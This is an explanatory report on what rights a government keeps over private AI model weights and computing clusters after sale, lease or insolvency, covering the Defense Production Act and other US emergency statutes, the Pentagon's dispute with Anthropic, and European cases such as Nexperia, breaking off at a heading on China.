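# Government rights over private AI models and computing clusters after sale, lease or insolvency

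## What the state wants to keep, and who owns it

Private companies own the most capable AI models in the United States, and government agencies mostly use them as paying customers. The company keeps the model, runs it on machines it owns or rents, and returns the answers. A government that relies on such a service depends on two assets it does not own. The first is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the AI model when run with suitable software and chips. The second is the training cluster, a site with the accelerators, network, power and cooling needed to train or run large models. Accelerators are specialised chips, such as GPUs, that do the computation for AI.

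Owners sell, lease and borrow against AI models and computing clusters, and sometimes lose them to creditors. The rights a government keeps afterwards depend on several bodies of law, mostly written for other purposes. Emergency statutes such as the US Defense Production Act let officials direct private production. Contracts can add rights that no statute gives, as Civil Reserve Air Fleet contracts do for airliners. Property, leasing and bankruptcy law determine whether any of these rights survive a change of owner.

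### Why governments care

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from the US Department of Defense. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck thousands of targets in the first days of their war with Iran, with help from AI platforms built by the software company Palantir. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later recalled being alarmed that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next such fight.

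He had Anthropic in mind, which develops the Claude models. In February the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Under the deal in the headline, which Anthropic announced on 27 October, civilian agencies get a 40 percent discount on Claude.

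The Pentagon meanwhile added two more suppliers' models to its internal AI portal at the end of August, as reported by Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A lawsuit described by Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, revealed that the department had also asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". But changing supplier still left the department dependent on a supplier's consent. OpenAI's defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

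Computing capacity has also become a military matter. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. It also reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and estimates that about 60 percent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May. The paper calls for more federal money for the sector, so it may overstate the risk of cascading failure. The shortage matters more here, because if every machine already has a customer, a government that needs capacity in an emergency cannot count on buying it, and an existing customer will have to give it up.

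### The weights

Model weights are a file that can be copied at almost no cost, leaving the original where it was. A government could therefore, in principle, hold the same model as its owner and deprive the owner only of exclusivity. Officials cannot recover a copy once it has gone to the wrong buyer, so a right to stop a transfer of weights is useful only if they can use it beforehand.

Developers that do not publish their model weights protect them mainly as trade secrets. Whether copyright covers weights produced by training is unsettled. Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the secrecy does, so owners are reluctant to let anyone, including a government, hold a copy. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that foreign states, or employees working under a false identity, might gain access to its models and other proprietary information, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's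 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Model weights also become outdated. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. This is an analyst's rule of thumb about test scores and is little guide to price, but it is hard to dispute that such leads shrink. A government that secured one set of weights for five years would spend most of that time with a model that others had overtaken, unless its right also covered successor models.

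### The cluster and its owners

The state cannot copy a cluster, so if it uses 1,000 accelerators, the owner's customers cannot use them. A cluster also often has no single owner to ask, because the land, building, power supply and chips can each belong to a different company with its own lenders.

The Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, shows how far this can go. Stargate is a data centre programme led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank, with the software company Oracle as a partner. From the ground up, the Abilene layers are these:

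- Land and power. The site is on a ground lease from Lancium, a developer that also provides the power infrastructure, according to Bisnow. Lancium's part ends there, as its chief executive explained to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*.
- Building. A joint venture of Blue Owl Capital, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure is developing the campus. CoStar reports a $7.1 billion loan for the second phase from lenders led by JPMorgan.
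- Occupation. Oracle holds a long lease on the site and sub-leases it to OpenAI, in the account of the technology writer Siegler.
- Chips. Oracle owns them, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres. TechSpot put Oracle's planned spending on Nvidia chips for the site at about $40 billion in 2025.

OpenAI uses the Abilene site but owns neither the building nor the chips. Ownership differs at two other Stargate sites, in Milam County, Texas, and in Ohio, where SoftBank is to own the hardware, according to Epoch AI's reading of the 2025 announcements.

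The company that uses the chips may not own them. In October 2026 the investment firm Blackstone and three banks announced a $63 billion financing in which a company set up for the purpose buys chips from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone’s President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026). SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI, is getting Nvidia chips in much the same way. A trust buys them and SpaceX pays rent for five years whether or not the chips still work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*. The cloud company CoreWeave put the GPUs for a March 2026 loan into a separate subsidiary, which is the borrower, as Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) explains. An official who signed an agreement only with the parent company would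 be dealing with a firm that does not own the chips.

Some developers can promise a government even less because they rent computing on contracts that can be cancelled at short notice. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus clusters near Memphis, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. In a post quoted in Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, called the arrangement a 180-day lease with mutual 90-day notice after that. Anthropic could not safely offer a government five years of access to those machines. Computing contracts are a significant part of its business. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

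### The rights a state can hold

An access right is a right to use a model or a share of a cluster that someone else owns. It normally comes from a contract, which sets its limits.

Requisition for use is compulsory temporary use by the state. The owner keeps title and gets the machines back at the end. Requisition for title is the compulsory transfer of ownership to the state, and the machines are not returned. The distinction is less clear for model weights than for machines, because a government that returns a file may still have a copy.

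A control right lets its holder approve, forbid or direct what the owner does with the asset or the company. This includes blocking transfers, such as a sale to a foreign buyer. One form is the golden share, a share or contract right that lets a state veto specified corporate decisions regardless of its economic stake.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* distinguishes between custody of a model, access to it, authority over its release and the final say in decisions, with seizure of the company as the most extreme case. It objects to the tendency in public debate to call all of these "nationalisation". It describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, as "state access without formal state control". Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The law firm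 HSF Kramer doubts that developers feel free to decline, given what the Commerce Department did ten days after the order was signed.

The department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off worldwide. The government exercised a very strong control right over the weights for 18 days, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. But that right did not entitle any agency to run either model, hold a copy or have Anthropic's engineers keep one working for it. The power to exclude others from a model is legally distinct from the power to use it, and officials who have only the power to exclude can end up with a model that nobody is running. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic similarly shut out a supplier,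 and by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other companies, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

A right to use a computing cluster can be hard to exercise, partly for physical reasons. Under a $5 billion debt facility of June 2025, lenders may take over xAI's Colossus cluster of 200,000 GPUs if the company defaults, and rent it out until they are repaid. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, questions what they would be getting, because GPUs in data centres fail at roughly 9 percent a year and a cluster's value depends on whether the people who know its faults are still there. The lenders might therefore struggle to run the cluster despite their express right to do so. A state whose only right was to veto the sale of Colossus would be in a weaker position,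 because it could block a buyer but would have no right to any computing time.

### What sale, lease and insolvency change

A sale, lease or insolvency can each change who owes the state a duty, who holds the asset, and whose claims rank ahead of the state's. The table gives the rough default under US law when the state's right comes from a contract. A special clause or statute can change that default.

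| Event | Who owes the duty | Who holds the asset | Whose claim comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the asset | The seller, unless the buyer takes the duty on | The buyer | Any lender whose security stays on the asset |
| Sale of the company's shares | The same company, under new controllers | The same company | The same lenders as before |
| Lease | Whichever of owner and tenant signed with the state | The tenant, until the lease ends | The owner and the owner's lenders |
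| Insolvency | The bankrupt company, until it rejects the contract or passes it on | The bankrupt company, and later a buyer or a lender | Lenders with security over the asset |

When a company sells its machines, the promises it made about them may not bind the buyer. The usual solution is novation, in which everyone involved agrees to replace one party to the contract with another, so that the duties pass to the new party. Private parties sometimes separate an asset from a related promise on purpose. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) describes a guarantee that Nvidia signed for a data centre building in Pike County, Ohio. The landlord is allowed to sell the building with its lease and keep the right to collect from Nvidia if the tenant fails. No filing yet shows a landlord doing so. Still, a buyer would be wrong to assume that the guarantee came with the building, and a government could make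 the same mistake about its own rights.

A tenant doesn't own the machines it leases, so its promises about them are good only while it has them, and it can lose them without choosing to. In the Anthropic financing, Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the senior lenders' losses, and it can take over the lease if Anthropic defaults. If the racks are sold instead, Broadcom makes up the difference between the proceeds and 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt. In Observer's example, if $100 is owed and the racks sell for $60, Broadcom would pay $12.50. A government whose access agreement was signed only by Anthropic would have no claim to the racks after a default.

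When a company enters bankruptcy court, a state could lose its call on a cluster through either rejection or a free-and-clear sale. In rejection, the bankrupt company stops performing a contract with the court's approval, leaving the other side with a damages claim. In a free-and-clear sale, the buyer takes the asset without earlier claims on it.

Sources disagree on how likely such failures are. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that many smaller computing companies will struggle to refinance their debt because the GPUs they pledged as collateral are losing value faster than they repay the loans. He cites an index of rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chip that fell about 57 percent between late 2023 and October 2025. Feeley is a commentator arguing for a position. A working paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su, summarised in Market Business News' *AI data center study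 traces how a missed payment can spread*, finds that existing exposures have substantial equity cushions, but that some projects that look separate depend on the same few tenants. If so, several clusters could get into financial trouble together, perhaps including the one a government was counting on as its reserve.

### A hypothetical developer

The following case is invented. It serves as a common test for the rights above.

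A developer owns its model weights and runs 40,000 accelerators, which draw about 60 megawatts, on land leased from the military. The chips secure $1.0 billion of debt. The state paid $100 million for security features at the site. For five years, the state may also call up 8,000 of the accelerators, which means activating a contract that gives the government use of them for 90 days in an emergency.

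The proportions of the invented case are realistic. Colossus 1 draws 300 megawatts for 200,000 GPUs, or 1.5 kilowatts each, the same as in the invented case. Epoch AI estimates Abilene at 824 megawatts and $31.2 billion. At that cost per megawatt, a 60-megawatt site would cost about $2.3 billion, so debt of $1.0 billion is plausible and even cautious. The call-up is modest, since it takes a fifth of the machines and one full activation uses as much computing as the whole cluster produces in 18 days.

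Here the state is landlord, paying customer and holder of an emergency right, which is a stronger position than any government has at Abilene under the ownership just described. But the position has two weaknesses from the start. The lender's security covers all 40,000 accelerators, including whichever 8,000 the state might call up. The call-up also covers only the machines and gives the state no right to run the developer's model on them.

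## What United States emergency law allows without a contract

Without a contract, the government needs a statute to compel a private company to supply its model or machines. The main one is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and other financial help for suppliers, and Title VII includes powers to collect information from businesses and to block certain corporate transactions.

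President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used Title VII of the DPA to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Those reports gave officials information about the weights but no right to use them, for which they would need Title I.

### Priority and compelled acceptance

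Section 101(a) of the DPA, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), lets the government issue rated orders, which a supplier must accept and perform ahead of other orders. The Commerce Department runs the rating system for most industrial goods and services. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. A company that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the original order. This helps the government when ownership is split. At Abilene, for example, an order to OpenAI could pass down to Oracle, which owns the chips.

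For AI services, priority means that the government gets the same product as other customers, but sooner. Rozenshtein describes this as the DPA's everyday use, including for software and IT services, and regards the authority as well established.

The president can also require any person he finds capable of doing the work to accept an order, so a company that has never dealt with the government can become a supplier against its will. However, the section excludes employment contracts, so an order binds the company but its engineers remain free to resign. This is a serious gap when only a few people know how to keep a cluster running, or when only a model's developers can adapt it.

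A company can refuse some rated orders. The Commerce Department's rules are in 15 C.F.R. 700.13, and they begin with a ground that will rarely help the owner of a busy cluster. A supplier that cannot deliver by the date in the order must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, but prior commitments to unrated customers are no excuse. Three other grounds matter more for AI. Unless the department directs otherwise, a supplier may refuse if:

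- the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment;
- the order is for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform;
- it makes the item or provides the service only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

A supplier that has made some sales during those two years must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold.

The effect of these grounds depends on what the government wants. A cloud company could hardly refuse an order for cluster time, because renting out accelerators is its business, but a developer that keeps its cluster for its own training could refuse. Suppose the invented developer of the previous section had rented 3,000 of its 40,000 accelerators to outside customers within the past two years and used the rest itself. Without the call-up contract, the state could insist on about 3,000 of the 8,000 accelerators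 it wants, and the developer could refuse to provide the other 5,000.

A developer that already sells access to a model must accept a government order for that access, but can insist on its regular terms. A copy of the weights is harder to get because most leading developers sell answers from their models and keep the weights to themselves, which fits the ground for refusing orders for items a supplier holds only for its own use. That ground is weaker if the developer has already installed its model on customers' machines. A developer could usually also refuse to retrain a model to a government specification, as a service it does not perform, unless it already makes special versions for customers.

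The Commerce Department can override all three grounds for refusal by issuing a direction. A company that still refused would have to argue that the DPA does not authorize the order, which was the central legal question in the dispute with Anthropic.

### Allocation

Section 101(a) also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, deciding who gets them, in what amounts and on what terms, if he judges it necessary or appropriate for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who found that presidents have hardly used the power since.

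Commerce Department regulations allow three forms of allocation. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive requires it to take or stop a particular action, and an allotment limits how much of something may go to a given use. The set-aside is the nearest thing in the statute to a call-up contract. The department could order the hypothetical developer to hold 8,000 accelerators ready, and the order could last longer than 90 days. But it would not settle security clearances, software or who runs the machines, which a contract could arrange beforehand.

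The department could use a directive to move a training run off a cluster, or an allotment to limit how many accelerators may serve private customers. Allocation could also apply to an existing model, since the DPA covers services as well as goods and allows the president to attach conditions. It fits the weights less well, because allocation divides up a limited supply and anyone who holds the weights can copy them. The government could still argue that the weights are a product or technical information within the DPA's definition of materials. Allocation fits retraining least well, because the retrained model does not exist until someone makes it.

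Under section 101(b), the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding, first, that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence and, second, that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption of the civilian market and appreciable hardship. An order to every cloud company to hold back a fifth of its machines would probably count as controlling general distribution, but an order to one company for 8,000 accelerators probably would not. The shortage of AI computing in 2026 would help a president make the first finding for accelerators, but would be of little help for model weights.

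The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I. Section 101(b) is worded more narrowly, and the requirement is also applied more narrowly in practice, since the Pentagon routinely places rated orders.

### Customers who lose their place

A cloud company that obeys a rated order will break promises to other customers. Under section 707 of the DPA, 50 U.S.C. 4557, no one is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the DPA, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court accepted this kind of excuse for airliners delivered late after military production for the Vietnam War had taken priority, even where officials had made their requests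 informally.

The shield is a defence against claims and does not entitle the company to repayment of its losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange failed to recover from the government what they had paid to settle veterans' claims. Because of the shield, a customer displaced from a computing cluster bears much of the loss. A firm whose training run stops halfway would have no claim for damages against the cluster's owner.

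The protection matters most for cluster time and priority access to a model, where an order displaces identifiable customers. It would also help a developer if a licensee complained that the developer had handed over the weights, but it could not make the weights secret again if the government's copy leaked. It may not stop a lender from repossessing chips after a missed payment, because the lender would be enforcing its security rather than claiming damages.

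### The threat to Anthropic

The government came close to testing Title I on a model in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and threatened to use the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. They disagreed over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had originally accepted these limits in its contract, but in January Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

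Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, points out that the threat could have meant that the government wanted the same Claude model without the contractual restrictions, or that it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the safeguards built into the model. The government has a stronger legal case for changing the contract terms than for requiring retraining, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

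The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that the DPA can be used to make companies accept orders for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees. He thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly, and that it did not. The default rule that lets companies refuse orders for items they do not supply gives his reading some support, but it is weak evidence of what Congress meant because the Commerce Department can lift it.

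Even the demand about contract terms depends on how the product is defined. The government could argue that it is asking only for different terms, because Claude has the same weights and capabilities whatever the contract allows. Anthropic could reply that it sells Claude to no one without usage limits, so an unrestricted service would be a new product. Under the priority power, Anthropic may also refuse a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. The government would do better to rely on the allocation power, under which the president sets the conditions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side is certain to win. Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open, but thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government.

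Anthropic could also have invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts are reluctant to find vast executive powers in ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court had recently used it against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents direct private production, so it plainly authorises some compulsion. That reply is strong for priority access to a product already on sale, but much weaker for an order to build a model that its developer has refused to build.

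The DPA gives the government some textual support for compelling retraining, because its definition of services includes development of a critical technology item. The government's case would also be stronger than the FBI's in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that does not itself grant power to compel production, and a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to give that authority. The DPA expressly grants a power to compel, but a court might still hesitate to extend it to software at odds with the company's own product.

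An order to retrain a model would also raise a First Amendment objection. If training choices are editorial choices, an order to remove a model's safeguards forces its developer to express values it rejects. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives this argument some support, since the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic curation as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes. Some lawyers deny that training a model is the developer's speech. The objection is weaker against a demand that concerns only contract terms, because the model's answers would stay the same.

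Bullock expected that if an order came, Anthropic would comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can take only days. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth might not need to win in court, since a credible threat can change a company's behaviour. But Anthropic refused, and the administration turned instead to excluding it from government work. A threat under an untested statute is therefore less reliable than a right the supplier has already accepted.

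### Whether any power to seize remains

Rated orders and allocations leave the machines with their owner. But Title II of the original DPA let the president requisition the ownership or use of equipment, materials and facilities when the need was immediate and he had exhausted other means of getting them on fair terms. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953 and has not revived it.

Some narrower powers remain outside the DPA. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. 3816, lets the president order articles or materials whose procurement Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. If a company refuses the order, does not give it precedence or fails to deliver, the president may take immediate possession of its plant and operate it. This is a requisition for use, with compensation, and the power has no expiry date.

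Section 18 would be difficult to apply to a cluster because Congress wrote it for plants and mines that produce goods, and computing time is more naturally a service. The government might argue that a set of weights is an article and the cluster is the plant that produces it. But a commercial model that millions of people use is hard to describe as procured exclusively for the armed forces. The argument would be stronger for a model trained under a military contract.

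The industrial mobilization provision of title 10 applies in time of war or when war is imminent. The president may order products of a type that a company usually makes or is capable of making. If the company refuses, he may take over a plant that can make arms or necessary supplies for the armed forces. Baker finds that the DPA lacks this kind of clear language about what a company is capable of making. But this statute, too, refers to manufacturing and plants. It is also uncertain whether "time of war" includes a war that Congress has not declared. In *United States v. Averette* (1970), the highest military court read the phrase in a different statute to mean a declared war, although the fighting in Vietnam was then at its height. A government fighting Iran would probably also rely on "when war is imminent".

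Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606, comes closer to covering a data centre's physical equipment. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president may close facilities for wire communication or authorise a government department to use or control them, with just compensation. A national emergency, which is a broader trigger, is enough only for radio stations. A data centre's network links are wire communication in the ordinary sense, but it is much less clear that the accelerators behind them are part of the facility. A court might suspect that the government was using a telecommunications law to obtain computing hardware.

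Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. This could matter at the Stargate sites where Japan's SoftBank is to own the hardware. But blocking a cluster would only freeze it, so the government could not run its own work there. IEEPA allows confiscation only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreign persons or states that took part, so it would not let the government take a cluster from an American company.

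The government can also condemn real estate under ordinary property statutes, which might give it a data centre's land and building. But leased chips are usually someone else's movable property, and model weights are neither real estate nor movable property. The power to take temporary possession of some plants after a refusal is also poorly suited to AI. None of the statutes described here gives the government a general power to take title to an American company's accelerators or model.

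### The president without a statute

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on whether a president can seize private property without authorization from Congress. That April, during the Korean War and with a steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The government argued that a stoppage would endanger the troops, and that the president could prevent it as chief executive and commander in chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 on 2 June. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither had given it.

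At the time, section 18 of the Selective Service Act and Title II of the DPA both authorized seizures under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either, and complained that the DPA procedure was too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. The Court did not accept inconvenience as a reason to bypass Congress.

A president who seized a cluster today would lack the general requisition power that Truman had available when he seized the steel mills. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The owner of a cluster could point out that Congress let the general requisition power expire more than seventy years ago and kept only narrower ones. The government would reply that AI is now used directly in military operations, which brings it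 closer to the commander in chief's own work than steel was. That distinction is reasonable for a system already running in a war, but it gives less support to a claim on a commercial data centre in Texas.

### The sunset and H.R. 7688

Title I is also temporary. Congress has reauthorised parts of the DPA at least 53 times, and the authority lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. After the second lapse, a short extension ran to 30 January 2026. The annual defence act then extended the authority to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), its August text for the next funding law, replaced that date with 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress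 Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

By 3 December Congress had not decided whether to extend the DPA again. In July the House passed its annual defence bill, which would extend the DPA through 2031, by 216 votes to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) still listed the defence bill and government funding as pending on 3 December. Another short funding law looked likely, and the White House had suggested that it could run to 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. That law would extend the DPA only if Congress again included it.

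If Title I lapses, the liability shield in section 707 and the authority to review and block foreign acquisitions remain, because neither has a sunset. Section 18 and the title 10 provision also continue, and the Commerce Department's rating system is partly based on them, so the Pentagon could still place some rated orders for military goods. Those orders would be a weak basis for demanding cloud computing or access to a model. The section 707 shield covers only orders under the DPA, so a supplier would have reason to ask which statute an official was using.

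A longer renewal might change the powers. The House's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031 and add a condition to Title I that the president be addressing a national emergency he has declared, a disaster declared under the Stafford Act or a public health emergency. In its August overview of the bill, the Congressional Research Service interprets this condition as limiting every use of Title I.

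As worded, the bill seems to make a smaller change, because it puts the condition into section 101(b), which restricts control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market. On that reading, the Pentagon could still place a rated order for cluster time without a declared emergency, and would need a declaration only to ration accelerators across the market. The bill would also limit such rationing to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days if the president reports to Congress that it is essential. Even if courts adopted the broader reading, a president could meet the condition fairly easily by proclaiming a national emergency, though he would have to show that the order addressed that emergency.

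Two less noticed changes matter for AI. The bill would delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so an order would have to be necessary for national defence. That would help a company that could show the government had other suppliers. But the bill would also let agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies, and those regulations might include the ones that let a company refuse a rated order.

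The House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion bill by mid-August. Its sponsor, Warren Davidson, offered the same Title I changes for the defence bill in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Officials should therefore check the final text of any renewal for these changes as well as the new date.

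### The powers and the four rights

A rated order survives a sale of the company's shares, because the company that received it still exists. After a sale of the cluster itself, the government may have to issue a new order to the buyer. It can do so without the seller's help, since Title I applies to any capable person and the DPA's definition of a person includes legal successors. This is an advantage over a contract, which may not bind the buyer at all, but it disappears if the weights or chips go to an owner abroad whom American courts can't reach. Bankruptcy raises further questions about enforcing an order.

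The table shows which of the four rights each power could give over an AI company's assets, assuming that Title I remains in force.

| Power | Access right | Requisition for use | Requisition for title | Control right | Effect of a change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA rated order | Yes, for services already on sale; doubtful for weights and retraining | No | No | Over the order of work only | Power continues; a buyer of the assets may need a new order |
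| DPA allocation | Yes, but largely untested | Close to it, for reserved capacity | No | Yes, over how capacity is used | Power continues; a buyer of the assets may need a new order |
| DPA review of foreign acquisitions | No | No | No | Yes, over covered transactions | A foreign purchase or investment can trigger it |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | Through an order for military goods | Yes, after refusal or failure; poor fit for clusters | No | While in possession | Power continues; the new operator must first receive an order |
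| Title 10 mobilization | Through an order for products, in or near war | Yes, after refusal; poor fit for clusters | No | While in possession | Power continues; the new operator must first receive an order |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Possibly, through network facilities | Yes, for wire facilities in war or threat of war | No | Yes, including closure | Little, while the facility stays in the country |
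| IEEPA | No | No | Only from foreign participants in hostilities or attacks | Yes, where there is a foreign interest | Can create or end the foreign interest |
| President without a statute | No | No, after *Youngstown* | No | No | None |

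## What emergency law allows in Europe and China

Since 2022, Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands have used emergency law to direct companies with foreign owners. None of the companies worked in AI, but unlike the American threat to Anthropic, these cases show what happens when an owner resists.

| Company and owner | What the state did | Legal basis | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
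| Gazprom Germania (Gazprom, Russia) | Gave the owner's voting rights to a German regulator | Foreign Trade and Payments Act, then Energy Security Act | April to November 2022 | Nationalisation |
| Rosneft Deutschland (Rosneft, Russia) | Gave the owner's voting rights to the same regulator | Energy Security Act | From September 2022, in renewable six-month terms | The refineries kept running and Rosneft kept title |
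| British Steel (Jingye, China) | Took power to direct the company to keep its blast furnaces running | Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | From April 2025, with no end date in the act | The furnaces stayed lit with public money |
| Nexperia (Wingtech, China) | Forbade changes to the company's assets without permission | Goods Availability Act 1952 | One year from 30 September 2025, but suspended after seven weeks | Production stayed in Europe, but the Chinese factories broke away |

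### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It produces silicon wafers mostly in Germany and the United Kingdom, then ships them to factories in China, Malaysia and the Philippines that cut, package and test the chips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since it came into force in 1952. He believed that the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving equipment, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang controlled outside the group. Karremans later told parliament that without the order, Nexperia's wafer production would soon have disappeared from Europe (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Economische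 Zaken*, 2025).

The order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, activities or personnel for one year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm European supply (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025), while normal production continued. The minister's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (Staatscourant, 2025) put his ministry's economic security staff in charge of checking compliance.

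Karremans rejected reports that the Netherlands had taken over the company, and described the state as a supervisor. He was right about the legal form, since the order gave the state a control right but no chips and no use of the factories.

### The court case

A separate court case changed who ran Nexperia. On 1 October several of its directors asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes over company management, to investigate. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. The state joined the case to explain its order, but in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands denied any responsibility for the court's measures.

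In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept the measures in place. It found indications that Zhang changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues and that Nexperia had stopped honouring agreements with the ministry. According to the court's own summary (Rechtspraak, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*), the minister's order played no role in the decision. Wingtech's holding company, Yuching, still owns the shares but has temporarily lost its voting majority.

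Karremans gave the court's measures as one reason he could suspend his own order, so the government benefited from directors willing to sue their chief executive. A state that wants to keep an AI developer in the country can't count on such directors, particularly if the whole management wants to leave.

### The response in China

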